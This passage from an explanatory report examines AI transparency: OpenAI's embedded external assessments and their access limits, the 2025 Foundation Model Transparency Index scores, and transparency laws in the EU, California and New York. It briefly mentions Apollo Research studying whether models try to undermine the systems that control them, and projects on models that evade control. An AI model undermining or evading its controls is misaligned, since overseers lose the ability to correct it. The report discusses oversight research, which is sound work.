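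On 16 November, OpenAI announced four longer assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One is Goodfire's work on training runs. In another, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six people examine whether models try to undermine the systems that keep them under control.

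Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will share saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more than black-box access, but critics consider it well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

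The restrictions also affect what assessors can publish. Apollo can't report what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because readers can then at least see where evidence is missing. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes a more basic objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

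So far, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the September pledges than any arrangement at OpenAI. But both companies still choose their evaluators and set the terms. These projects mostly concern models that evade control or help people build weapons, so none of them would have caught the advice Maria received.

### What policymakers can compare

A policymaker who hears about Maria needs to know whether other companies' chatbots make the same mistake. Suppose one company reports that its chatbot gave correct advice on 98 percent of 50 questions the company wrote itself, and another reports 91 percent on 2,000 real messages from clinics. The second chatbot may well be safer. To find out, someone has to give both chatbots the same test, with questions that neither has seen in training.

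The best-known comparison across companies, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers' disclosure on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, the models themselves and the effects of their use. One indicator covers how a developer acquires training data. OpenAI had written that it used public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM judged in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* that this left the exact methods unclear.

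The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and what effects that use has. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

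The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers replaced or tightened many indicators, so the same disclosure could earn fewer points than before. They also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and the two in last place. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used for training. Meta's score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, more than the changes to the index's indicators are likely to explain. Companies also cooperated less with the index's researchers. In 2025, 30 percent of those contacted agreed to prepare a report, compared with 74 percent a year earlier.

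A high score on the index doesn't mean that anyone understands the model. IBM could earn 95 points with a model whose computation nobody can follow, while DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below average even though they publish their weights. Policymakers can best use the index as a list of facts that companies could disclose, since at least one company has already disclosed many of them.

### What the law makes companies show

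Some laws with "transparency" in their name would have done little to inform Maria. Smith and colleagues point to Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which mainly ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Only 7 percent of users included a label with this information among their three choices for the headache question.

Other rules make developers reveal more, often to officials or business customers. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models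 to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the most powerful models. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so Maria's heart attack would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

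The European, Californian and New York laws don't require developers to explain how a model computes its answers. The EU's AI Act comes closest, with an annex that requires developers to describe the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the main design choices and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters". A developer could describe all of this without being able to say why the chatbot told Maria to rest. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but that explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, much like the reasons a lender must give for refusing a loan.

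Developers cannot currently give a full account of a model's computation, so lawmakers could hardly require one, but they can give officials access to examine the model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including its source code. With this access, officials could run ordinary tests now and try better interpretability methods as researchers develop them.
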